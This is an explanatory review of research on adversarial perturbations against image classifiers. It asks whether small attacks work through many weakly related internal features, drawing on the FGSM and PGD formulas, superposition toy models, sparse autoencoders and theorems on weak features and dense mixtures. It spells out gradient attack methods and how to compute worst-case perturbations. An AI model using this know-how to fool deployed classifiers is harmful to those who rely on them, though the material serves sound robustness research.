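# Do small adversarial perturbations work by changing many weakly related features?

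## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, chosen to make the classifier return a wrong label while a person would still give the original one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) gave the classic example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved the pixel values up or down by .007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

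It is an open question what changed inside the network to produce the new label. A network computes its answer in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often describe these numbers as a mixture of features, which are properties of the picture, such as a colour or a texture, that the network represents. On the narrow account, the perturbation changes a few class-specific features, meaning features that are strong evidence for a particular class. It weakens some that indicate a panda, such as the dark eye patches, and strengthens some that indicate a gibbon. On the rival, diffuse account, the perturbation changes a great many features by a tiny amount each. Most of them have little to do with either animal, and the tiny effects add up in the final scores.

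In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a stark version of the diffuse account, in which perturbations look like noise because attacks hit features that are "totally unrelated except for the fact that they're in superposition" with the attacker's real targets. Features in superposition have overlapping directions. The claim examined here adds the condition that the attacker may change the input only slightly.

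### Budgets, norms and attacks

The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that the attacker may use. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. If f is the classifier, x the picture and δ the perturbation, then x + δ is an adversarial example when ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must equal one particular wrong label. ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number. Three norms are common. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

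The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. For example, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 2/255 (about 0.008), an L2 size of about 0.43 and an L1 size of about 24. An attacker limited to an L1 size of 24 could instead turn 24 of the numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,048 unchanged, which an L∞ limit of 2/255 rules out. An L∞ limit restricts how much each number changes but not how many numbers change, so attacks under it tend to change nearly all the pixels. Because this spread across pixels follows from the norm, it is not evidence that the perturbation is spread across internal features.

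Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its images are almost pure black and white, and people can easily read the perturbed digits.

Attackers who can inspect the network usually follow its gradient. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the output of a network with weights θ moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used on the panda, takes a single step:

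x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Each pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took as their main attack projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

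The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back within it. A targeted attack instead steps against the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants, which lowers that loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the runs for any one picture ended at similar losses. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD.

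### Features, and two instruments for reading them

In work on the internals of networks, a feature is usually a direction in a layer's activations. The working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that the activations h are roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Here vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is how strongly the picture activates it. Stevinson and colleagues cite experiments in which changing activations along such a direction also changed the network's output. This is decent support for the sum, but the sum may not describe every layer well.

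Superposition occurs when M, the number of features, exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer. A layer of 512 numbers can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that, because most features are absent from most pictures, but their directions must then overlap. Suppose a later part of the network measures feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ. If the directions have length one, the result is aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the value of feature j and the rest is interference. On ordinary pictures, few features are active and the interference stays small. An attacker can look for combinations of features that ordinary pictures never produce, and experiments on small networks have shown in detail how this succeeds. Overlap is hard to avoid in practice. For example, ResNet-18, a common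 image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a final layer of 512 numbers.

Researchers cannot observe a trained network's features directly. One way to estimate them is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that converts a layer's activations into a long list of feature strengths, almost all zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, weighted by their strengths. The SAE is trained to rebuild the activations accurately, with either a penalty on non-zero strengths or a cap on their number. Gorton and Lewis, for instance, trained SAEs with eight features for every dimension of the layer, and in one version allowed only 8, 16 or 32 features to be active at once. Researchers do not choose the features beforehand, so they have to work out afterwards what each one represents. The rebuilding is never perfect, so an attack may also act on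 something the SAE has missed.

A linear probe starts from a concept chosen by the researcher, who labels pictures for it and fits a linear classifier to predict the label from a layer's activations. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* (Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues, 2024) did this for colours and shapes in pictures of fruit and vegetables, with a separate logistic regression for each concept at each layer. If an attack makes the network classify a lemon as a tomato, one can then check how the outputs of the "ovaloid" and "sphere" probes change. This is a natural way to look for the narrow account, but probes detect only the concepts somebody thought to label, so probes for lemon-like and tomato-like properties would miss many small changes in features that nobody has named.

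### The dispute of 2019

An earlier debate was about a related question, whether attacks exploit something real in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that they exploit "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one towards another class and relabelled it with that class, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was changed to a fixed other class, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed part of the effect to faint traces of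 ordinary, robust features, which accounted for at least 23.5 points out of 88 in one random-label version. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) then built attacks meant to carry no such predictive patterns. Each step pushed the classifier under attack towards the wrong class while keeping ten other classifiers on the right one. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD attacks fooled the freshly trained classifier 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attacks, the resulting classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 23.7% with PGD. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had never meant to attribute all attacks to non-robust features.

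Later papers have continued to debate both halves of the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the first half, arguing that truly useful features should be enough on their own to learn good representations.

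None of the 2019 experiments counted features inside a network, so they do not show whether the narrow or the diffuse account is correct. Nakkiran's attacks would fit the diffuse account if they exploited overlaps specific to one network, but they would fit plain overfitting just as well. Nakkiran gave an example of overfitting in which a network was trained to tell noisy all-black pictures from noisy all-white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A change of .01 per pixel value changed the network's classification of almost every test picture, although a simple linear classifier for the same task withstands changes of up to .9.

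### Two ambiguous phrases

"Weak attack" can describe the budget or the optimiser, and the claim is only about small budgets. A small-budget attack is weak because the attacker may change the input only slightly. A one-step attack such as FGSM is weak as a search method because it follows one gradient and often misses the most damaging perturbation within the budget. These are independent, since one can run FGSM at 8/255 and PGD at 1/255. Mądry and colleagues also use "weaker" for attacks by someone who has no direct access to the network.

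Comparing FGSM and PGD at the same budget does not show what happens when the budget shrinks. Suppose a researcher runs both attacks on the same pictures at 8/255 and finds that FGSM activates fewer extra features. A reader who classes FGSM as a "weak attack" could conclude that weak attacks affect fewer features and mistake this for evidence against the claim.

"Weakly related" can mean either weakly predictive or interfering. A weakly predictive feature gives a little real evidence about the class. In Nakkiran's example, photographs of planes usually have a blue background, so blue counts somewhat towards "plane", and an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may tint the picture blue. An interfering feature is unrelated to the class in meaning, but its direction overlaps with one that the network uses to decide the class. For example, brickwork might be equally common in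 pictures of pandas and gibbons, but its direction might lie partly along the one from which the network computes the gibbon score. Two measurements distinguish these cases: the correlation between the feature's strength and the label over ordinary pictures, and the dot product of the feature's direction with the direction that separates the two class scores. Blue has a modest correlation with "plane", while brickwork has a correlation near zero with the label but a nonzero dot product.

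In the relabelling experiment, the new classifier learned to label ordinary pictures from the perturbations, which on the face of it means that they contained patterns that predict the class. The experiment should therefore not be mistaken for proof that attacks use features unrelated to the class. How strongly the patterns predict the class is less clear. Ilyas and colleagues refer to "highly predictive" features in their abstract, but their formal definition of a useful feature f requires only that the average of y·f(x), with the label y coded as +1 or −1, be at least some positive number ρ. A weakly predictive feature can meet that requirement. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain the result, because in their view attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They did not test this explanation, and the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm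 it.

### Four claims in one

The claim bundles together four statements, and a study can support one of them while leaving the rest untouched:

1. The perturbation works through many features, each contributing a little.
2. Those features are only weakly related to the original class and to the class that the attack produces.
3. They cause the error, and the class-specific features do not.
4. The smaller the budget, the more widely the attack spreads over features.

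Evidence that an attack works through many features has to come from each feature's share of the effect. The attack is spread out if no small group of features accounts for most of the change in the gap between the two class scores. If five features account for 90% of that change, the attack is narrow, even if a thousand others also became active. A count of active features is therefore weak evidence, because it weights every feature equally. The effective number of features avoids this problem because it is calculated from the shares.

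Testing the second statement requires measuring how the contributing features respond to ordinary pictures. The statement gains support if they respond about equally to pandas, gibbons and everything else, and loses support if the largest contributors are the features that real gibbons activate most. A study should also report which of the two senses of "weakly related" it has found. A small but reliable correlation with the label suggests weakly predictive features, while overlap without correlation suggests interfering ones.

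To test causation, a researcher can run the attacked picture through the network, reset chosen features in one layer to their values for the clean picture, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If resetting the weakly related features restores the "panda" classification and resetting the class-specific ones does not, the third statement holds for that layer. The reverse result would refute it for that layer. The choice of layer matters because the class scores are themselves class-specific, so every successful attack changes something class-specific by the end. A shift in "gibbon" features near the output is therefore compatible with both accounts. The accounts differ on whether that shift begins as a direct change to a few such features or builds up from many small changes in earlier layers.

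Testing the fourth statement requires running the same attack on the same network at several budgets. If the statement is true, the effective number of features should rise as ε falls, so a number that stays flat or falls counts against it. Two artefacts can distort this result. A smaller perturbation pushes fewer features past the threshold for being counted as active, so a raw count may fall even when the shares have not changed. A smaller budget also fools the network on fewer pictures, mostly those that were already close to the boundary between two classes. If the researcher averages over successful attacks only, the pictures at 1/255 are therefore an easier set than those at 8/255, and this difference can be mistaken for an effect of the budget.

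## What theory says about spreading a small budget

The diffuse account goes back to an argument about linear classifiers, from which Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM. A linear classifier multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every input by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or εmn if their average absolute value is m. With ε and m fixed, this increase grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.1, moving each input by 2/255 changes the score by about 2.4.

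Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its signs match the weights' signs only about half the time and most of the contributions cancel. In the same example, random signs typically change the score by about 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference when they trained networks on perturbed MNIST digits. A network trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% of the digits they attacked with FGSM, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on digits perturbed by FGSM reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

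For a linear classifier, no perturbation within a given L∞ budget does more damage than the one FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was the pattern of the weights' signs, and they noted that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

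The features in this argument are pixels, but the argument also applies inside a network, wherever a unit adds up many activations. An attacker who can shift all of those activations slightly at once, each in the direction that helps the attack, can change the unit's sum by a large amount.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear because this makes them easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLUs is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from a picture to its attacked version crosses many of these regions, and that lines in the FGSM direction cross more of them than lines in random directions. The paper presents this as a refutation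 of the linear explanation. The result does refute the assumption that the network is one linear function around each picture. But a count of regions does not measure how much the slope changes between them, and if the slope changes little, the sum of small effects still works roughly as described.

### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) turned the argument into a model of data whose features differ in how well they predict the class. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

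If there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03, the sign of any one of them gives the right label about 51.2% of the time. Their average has the same mean, 0.03 in the direction of the label, but a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

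If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of their average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Each feature moves by 6% of its standard deviation, so no single one looks unusual. The same shift would move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this model, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under an L∞ attack with a budget of 2η. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy keeps at most 19% under attack. A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by using the weak features, which the attacker controls. They also proved that adversarially training a linear classifier produces one with accuracy p, with or without an attack, for any budget below 1. In the example, its accuracy would be 95% because it relies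 on the strong feature.

This model satisfies three of the four statements in the claim. The attack works through many features, they are only weakly related to the class, and they cause the error. "Weakly related" here means weakly predictive, not interfering. But Tsipras and colleagues put the weak features into the data, so the model shows that the diffuse account is coherent, not that photographs fit it. In a modest check on MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while an adversarially trained one dropped the pixels below a certain level of correlation. Tsipras and colleagues added that, with limited training data, some of the ordinary classifier's small weights could come from noise.

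### How the norm decides the spread

The weak features in this model are fragile only under some norms. Shifting 10,000 features by 0.06 each takes a perturbation with an L2 length of 6, whereas reversing the strong feature, from +1 to −1, takes a length of 2. An attacker with an L2 budget would therefore find it easier to reverse the strong feature than to shift the weak ones.

A smaller example with invented numbers makes the effect of the norm easier to see. A linear classifier uses one strong feature with weight 1 and 1,000 weak features with weight 0.05 each, and the attacker applies the budget ε directly to the features.

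| Norm | Best use of the budget | Change in score | Share due to weak features | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Move every feature by ε | 51ε | 98% | 743 |
| L2 | Move each feature in proportion to its weight | 1.87ε | 71% | 12 |
| L1 | Spend everything on the strong feature | ε | 0% | 1 |

Under L∞, moving one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attacker moves them all. The strong feature contributes ε, and the 1,000 weak ones together contribute 1,000 × 0.05ε = 50ε. The effective number of features is the square of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their squares, or 51² / (1 + 1,000 × 0.05²) = 51² / 3.5 ≈ 743.

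An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared movements, so the attacker changes the output most by moving each feature in proportion to its weight. A weak feature with a twentieth of the strong feature's weight then moves a twentieth as far and contributes 1/400 as much to the change. A thousand of these weak features together still contribute 2.5 times as much as the strong one. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute movements, so the attacker does best by moving only the feature with the largest weight. Experiments with L1 attacks on trained networks can test that prediction.

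The L2 row also shows why a study should report more than one measure of spread. The weak features account for 71% of the effect, which alone would suggest a diffuse attack. But the strong feature's 29% share dominates the sum of squares, so the effective number is only 12, which alone would suggest a fairly narrow one.

### From pixels to features

A real attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, which the network converts into changes to features. For small perturbations, this conversion is approximately linear: Δa ≈ Jδ, where δ lists the pixel changes, Δa lists the feature changes, and J is the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row j and column i is the rate at which feature j changes with pixel i. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the score changes by about w·Jδ. Feature j's share of that change is wⱼ(Jδ)ⱼ / (w·Jδ).

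A limit on pixel changes therefore does not impose the same kind of limit on feature changes. Suppose the score depends on a single feature, which responds to a pattern covering an entire 32-by-32 colour picture. An L∞ attack changes all 3,072 pixel values, yet its effective number of features is 1. Conversely, if 500 features all respond to one pixel, an L1 attack that changes only that pixel changes all 500 features.

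The Jacobian also makes some features easier to move than others. Consider two features whose pixel weights both have an L2 length of 1. One responds to a single pixel and the other responds equally strongly to all 3,072. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can move the first by ε and the second by √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. An L∞ budget therefore makes it easier to move features that respond to broad or finely textured patterns, whether or not those features are specific to a class. Predicting how widely an attack spreads over features requires knowing both the norm and the network's Jacobian.

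### Does a smaller budget mean more spread?

In a linear model, shrinking the budget does not change how the best perturbation is spread across features. Under any of the three norms, that perturbation is ε times a fixed pattern that depends only on the weights. Halving the budget halves every feature's contribution, so the shares and the effective number of features stay the same. The Tsipras model is an example. At budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the accuracy of averaging the weak features falls to 97.7%, 84.1% and 50%, but the attacker moves all 10,000 of them equally at every budget.

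Attacks can therefore spread more widely as the budget shrinks only if the network is nonlinear. Even then, the trend cannot continue to arbitrarily small budgets. A ReLU network is linear close to almost any picture, so once the budget is very small, the shape of the best perturbation stops changing and the effective number stays constant. It can rise or fall only over a range of larger budgets.

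Whether a small budget produces a narrow or a broad attack depends on where the network places its thresholds. In the example with one strong and 1,000 weak features under an L∞ budget, suppose that each weak feature has no effect until it has moved by 0.1. At a budget of 0.05, only the strong feature contributes, so the effective number is 1. At 0.2, each weak feature contributes 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.005, and the effective number is about 416. At a budget of 1, it is about 700. In this case, small budgets produce narrow attacks, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

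*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) shows how much protection such thresholds can give. In its model of data, each input contains only about k of d possible features, whose directions are at right angles to one another. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features, with weights of similar size. The main results use k = d^0.36, so with 10,000 possible features, each input contains about 28. A linear classifier adds up all 10,000, and an attacker can reverse its decision with an L2 perturbation of order 1/√d, or 0.01 ignoring constant factors. A classifier that sets every small feature value to zero before adding resists perturbations up to nearly the order of 1/√k, or about 0.19. Slightly changing thousands of absent features doesn't affect it, because none of them reaches the threshold.

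A single threshold after the sum works differently, because it changes only the smallest budget that has an effect. Suppose a unit adds up all 1,001 features of the earlier example and outputs nothing until the total passes 5. The attacker still wants the largest total, so under L∞ the best perturbation still moves every feature by ε, and the effective number is 743 at any budget above 5/51, or about 0.1.

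A weaker version of the claim is true in this case. The minimum number of features the attacker must change to pass the threshold rises as the budget falls. At a budget of 5, changing the strong feature alone could be enough. At 0.5 the attacker would need at least 181 features, and at 0.1 at least 981. But PGD and FGSM maximise the loss rather than minimise the number of features changed. Under L∞, this means changing every feature that helps, even at large budgets.

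The best attack itself is more spread out at smaller budgets only if the threshold applies to the strong feature. Such a threshold is plausible for a class-specific feature that is absent from the clean picture, such as a gibbon's face in a photograph of a panda. Suppose the strong feature now has weight 20 but no effect until it has moved by 0.5, and the weak features have no threshold. At a budget of 0.25, the weak features produce the whole effect and the effective number is 1,000. At a budget of 1, the strong feature contributes 10 out of 60 and the effective number falls to about 35.

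Theory gives no general prediction about how a small budget spreads across features. The spread can shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on whether weakly related features are already active in the clean image while the decisive class-specific ones are some way below their thresholds. Researchers have to measure this in each network.

### Dense mixtures in trained networks

All these examples assume a network that responds weakly to each of many features. Theorists have proved that ordinary training produces such networks in some simple settings, even when there is a more robust network that classifies clean inputs just as well.

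Allen-Zhu and Li studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on the data described above. They proved that a typical useful neuron ends up with weights of roughly this form:

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w*ⱼ′Mⱼ′

Here Mⱼ is the direction of the feature that the neuron mainly detects. The sum runs over all the other features, and w*ⱼ′ is the weight of feature j′ in the true labelling rule. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture because it contains a tiny amount of nearly every other feature. It builds up because gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in directions that correlate with the label on average. One such direction is the combination of all the features, each signed according to the label it favours, so every neuron gradually acquires some of it.

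The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs. An input of length 1 contains only about 28 of the 10,000 features, and the mixture's response to it is of order k/d, or 0.003. A perturbation that pushes all 10,000 features towards the wrong label matches the mixture exactly, and the response per unit of length is of order k/√d, or 0.28. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that such a perturbation, with a length slightly below 1/√k, makes the trained network misclassify almost every input. At that length each feature moves by about 0.002, while features present in the original input have values of at least 0.19. More training data does not help, and the same perturbation works on separately trained networks because it depends only on the labelling rule.

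In this setting, the theorem supports the claim that the attack works through many features, each only weakly related to the class because the label depends on a weighted vote among the 28 or so that are present. A second result supports causation. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that continuing with adversarial training makes the network robust to perturbations of nearly 1/√k, while changing the weights by a vanishing fraction of their total size. In effect, this training removes the mixture and leaves the main features almost unchanged, so the main features cannot have been the source of the weakness.

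Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for dense perturbations in real networks. They attacked AlexNet and two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, then rebuilt each perturbation from filters that an adversarially trained network had learned, using the lasso, a regression method that favours few terms. Perturbations computed against ordinarily trained networks needed more filters than those computed against adversarially trained ones. This fits the theorem but is only moderate evidence for the claim. The number of filters needed to rebuild a perturbation can differ from the number that contributed to the error, because a filter can make up much of the perturbation and have little influence on the class scores.

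The proof applies to two-layer networks when the feature directions are exactly perpendicular, each input has fewer than √d features, and the training procedure raises the biases on a fixed schedule. Allen-Zhu and Li describe their work as a very provisional step and expect mixtures learned from natural images to have structure beyond density. They also point out that for some kinds of data ordinary training already gives the most robust classifier possible, so gradient descent does not always produce dense mixtures.

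### Training that averages clusters

Another group of theorems concerns classes made up of several clusters, as a class "vehicle" might contain cars, ships and planes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) considered k clusters in d dimensions, whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. Each cluster belongs wholly to one of two classes. A two-layer network can classify this data robustly with one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold high enough that it stays off for inputs from every other cluster. Reversing this network's decision takes an L2 perturbation longer than √d/8.

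Gradient descent does not find that network. Frei and colleagues proved that the solutions to which training converges classify new inputs well but fail under the perturbation

z = η · Σ y⁽ʲ⁾μ⁽ʲ⁾

which an attacker subtracts from inputs of class +1 and adds to inputs of class −1. Here μ⁽ʲ⁾ is the centre of cluster j, y⁽ʲ⁾ is its class, η is a small positive number, and the sum runs over all k clusters. If neither class is rare, the length of z is at most of order √(d/k). With 100 clusters, and ignoring constant factors, that is a tenth of the length of a cluster centre. The result holds for any number of neurons, and the same z works for almost every input and for every network to which training might converge.

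The explanation resembles the difference between applying a threshold to each feature and applying one to their sum. In the robust network, an input from one cluster activates one neuron, so a small perturbation matters only along that neuron's direction. The trained network, much like a linear classifier, is sensitive to all k directions at once, so small steps along each of them add up.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that this sensitivity arises because each neuron learns the average of the cluster centres in its class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that this averaging occurs in a slightly different setting, where the second layer of weights is fixed. After a finite number of training steps, each neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of the centres in its class, whether positive or negative.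 Such a network fails at perturbations of order √(d/k), although there exists a network that withstands perturbations of order √d.

Li and colleagues also proved that finer labels remove the weakness. If the training labels identify each input's cluster instead of its class, each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class decision resists perturbations of order √d. They tested this with ResNet-18 by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood L2 attacks on the two-group decision better than networks trained on only the two group labels, and the result on MNIST was similar. This supports averaging as one source of weakness, but averaging cannot be the only source, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on all ten labels and attacks at 8/255 still fool them almost every time.

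Min and Vidal showed the effect of making each neuron damp weak inputs. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half in each class, with centres of length 1, and the input is a centre from the positive class. An averaging network, which doesn't damp weak inputs, compares the summed strengths of the positive and negative clusters. The attacker lowers all 50 positive strengths by 0.01 and raises all 50 negative ones by 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.1. The positive sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative sum rises from 0 to 0.5, so a slightly larger perturbation would change the network's answer.

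Another classifier gives each cluster its own neuron and squares the neuron's output. The 50 negative clusters then contribute 0.01² each, or 0.005 in total, against 0.98 for the correct cluster. Min and Vidal proved that such a classifier resists perturbations up to a length of about 0.71. Just beyond that length, an attacker can succeed by moving the input halfway towards one centre of the other class, which changes only two features. The fragile averaging network therefore fails to a small attack spread over many features, while the more robust classifier fails to a larger attack on a few. This comparison doesn't establish the claim about budgets, which concerns one network attacked at several budgets. The averaging network's best L2 attack keeps the same even spread as the budget grows.

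The cluster theorems support the claim that an attack works through many features. In the example with 100 clusters, each contributes equally and the effective number of features is 100. The theorems give little support to the claim that these features are only weakly related to the class. An input near the centre of a positive cluster is certain to be positive, so each centre is a class-specific feature. It looks weak because it is rare. With 100 equally common clusters, the correlation between belonging to one of them and the label is only about 0.1. Sorting features by correlation alone would therefore make an attack on 100 class-specific features look like an attack on weakly related ones.

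The assumptions are also far from real image classifiers. Frei and colleagues' condition allows at most nine clusters when the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, the cluster centres are perpendicular and each cluster has a radius of about 1. Li and colleagues require the number of dimensions to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, so ten clusters would need about ten billion dimensions. They say this requirement is probably stricter than necessary, and in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions the neurons did average as predicted. None of these proofs covers more than two layers, and later layers in a deep network could amplify or block a small change.

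The theorems also do not cover superposition, because none of them involves more features than dimensions. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures arise even though the feature directions do not overlap, which agrees with the conclusion of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that neurons can respond to several features even when the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Gorton and Lewis describe an attack with the same arithmetic, in which small changes to many overlapping features add up in one target feature. A perturbation that spreads over many features could therefore come from either dense mixtures or superposition, and telling them apart requires networks in which the experimenter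 knows the features and controls how much they overlap.

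## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

In small networks, researchers can choose the features themselves and calculate how much every pair of directions overlaps. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed the network on which most of these experiments build. Its input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1. The network compresses this into a shorter list, h = Wx, where column j of W is the direction of feature j, and then tries to reconstruct the original values:

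x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The output for feature j therefore depends on row j of the table WᵀW, which contains the overlap of feature j with every feature, including itself. If all the directions are at right angles, the first row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and the first output depends only on the first feature. In superposition, the row looks more like (1, c, −c, c, …), where c is a small number. Each small entry lets an unrelated feature affect the output.

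### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that a network represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, each as a direction of length 1. However the network arranges them, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two features is at least about 0.2. For simplicity, let every overlap be either 0.2 or −0.2.

On an ordinary input, only a few features are active. If three features each have a value of 0.5, each one adds 0.1 to the readout of some absent feature or subtracts 0.1 from it. The total exceeds 0.2 only when all three add, which is one case in eight. A network can suppress this interference by learning a negative bias. With a bias of −0.2, the ReLU outputs zero in the other seven cases, which is the correct output for an absent feature.

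An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.3 can produce a large error despite the bias. The best perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its entry in the target feature's row. It raises the target feature by 0.13 and moves each of the other 99 features by 0.027, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative. Each of these 99 changes raises the readout by only about 0.005, but together they raise it by 0.53. The readout rises by 0.67 in total and the bias removes 0.2 of that, so the network outputs 0.47 for a feature whose real value is 0.13.

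The other features account for 80% of the rise, and the effective number of features is about 21. If the features did not overlap, the attacker could raise the readout by at most 0.3, and only by raising the feature itself by 0.3.

When the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the squares of the entries in each row add up to the number of features per dimension, which is 5 here. By the same arithmetic, the best attack on one output should be roughly √5, or about 2.2, times as powerful as it would be without overlap. Vulnerability should therefore rise with the number of features per dimension.

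Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks on increasingly sparse inputs, because networks put more features into superposition when inputs are sparser. They limited each perturbation's L2 length to a tenth of the average input's. Gradient searches worked badly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs output zero, and so have zero gradient, 99% of the time. The researchers instead used WᵀW to calculate the best perturbation for each output and kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

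They also point out that more training data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse inputs even when the data are unlimited. This weakness therefore differs from the overfitting in Nakkiran's example of noisy black and white pictures. They are reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations that do not involve it.

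### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a more conventional attack. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.1. They measured superposition by the sum of the squared entries of W per dimension. This is roughly the number of features represented per dimension, because the network gives each feature it represents a direction of length about 1. The attack added a little noise to the input to avoid zero gradients, then took one gradient step to increase the squared error over all 100 outputs, within an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length.

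Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one clear dip where the networks had arranged their features in antipodal pairs. The two features in an antipodal pair point in exactly opposite directions. Twenty dimensions have room for 40 features arranged this way, and each feature has an overlap of −1 with its partner and none with the other 38. The arrangement works well on ordinary inputs because an active feature makes its partner's readout negative, and the ReLU turns that into zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same set-up and describes opposite directions as the arrangement that best suppresses activation from one feature to another.

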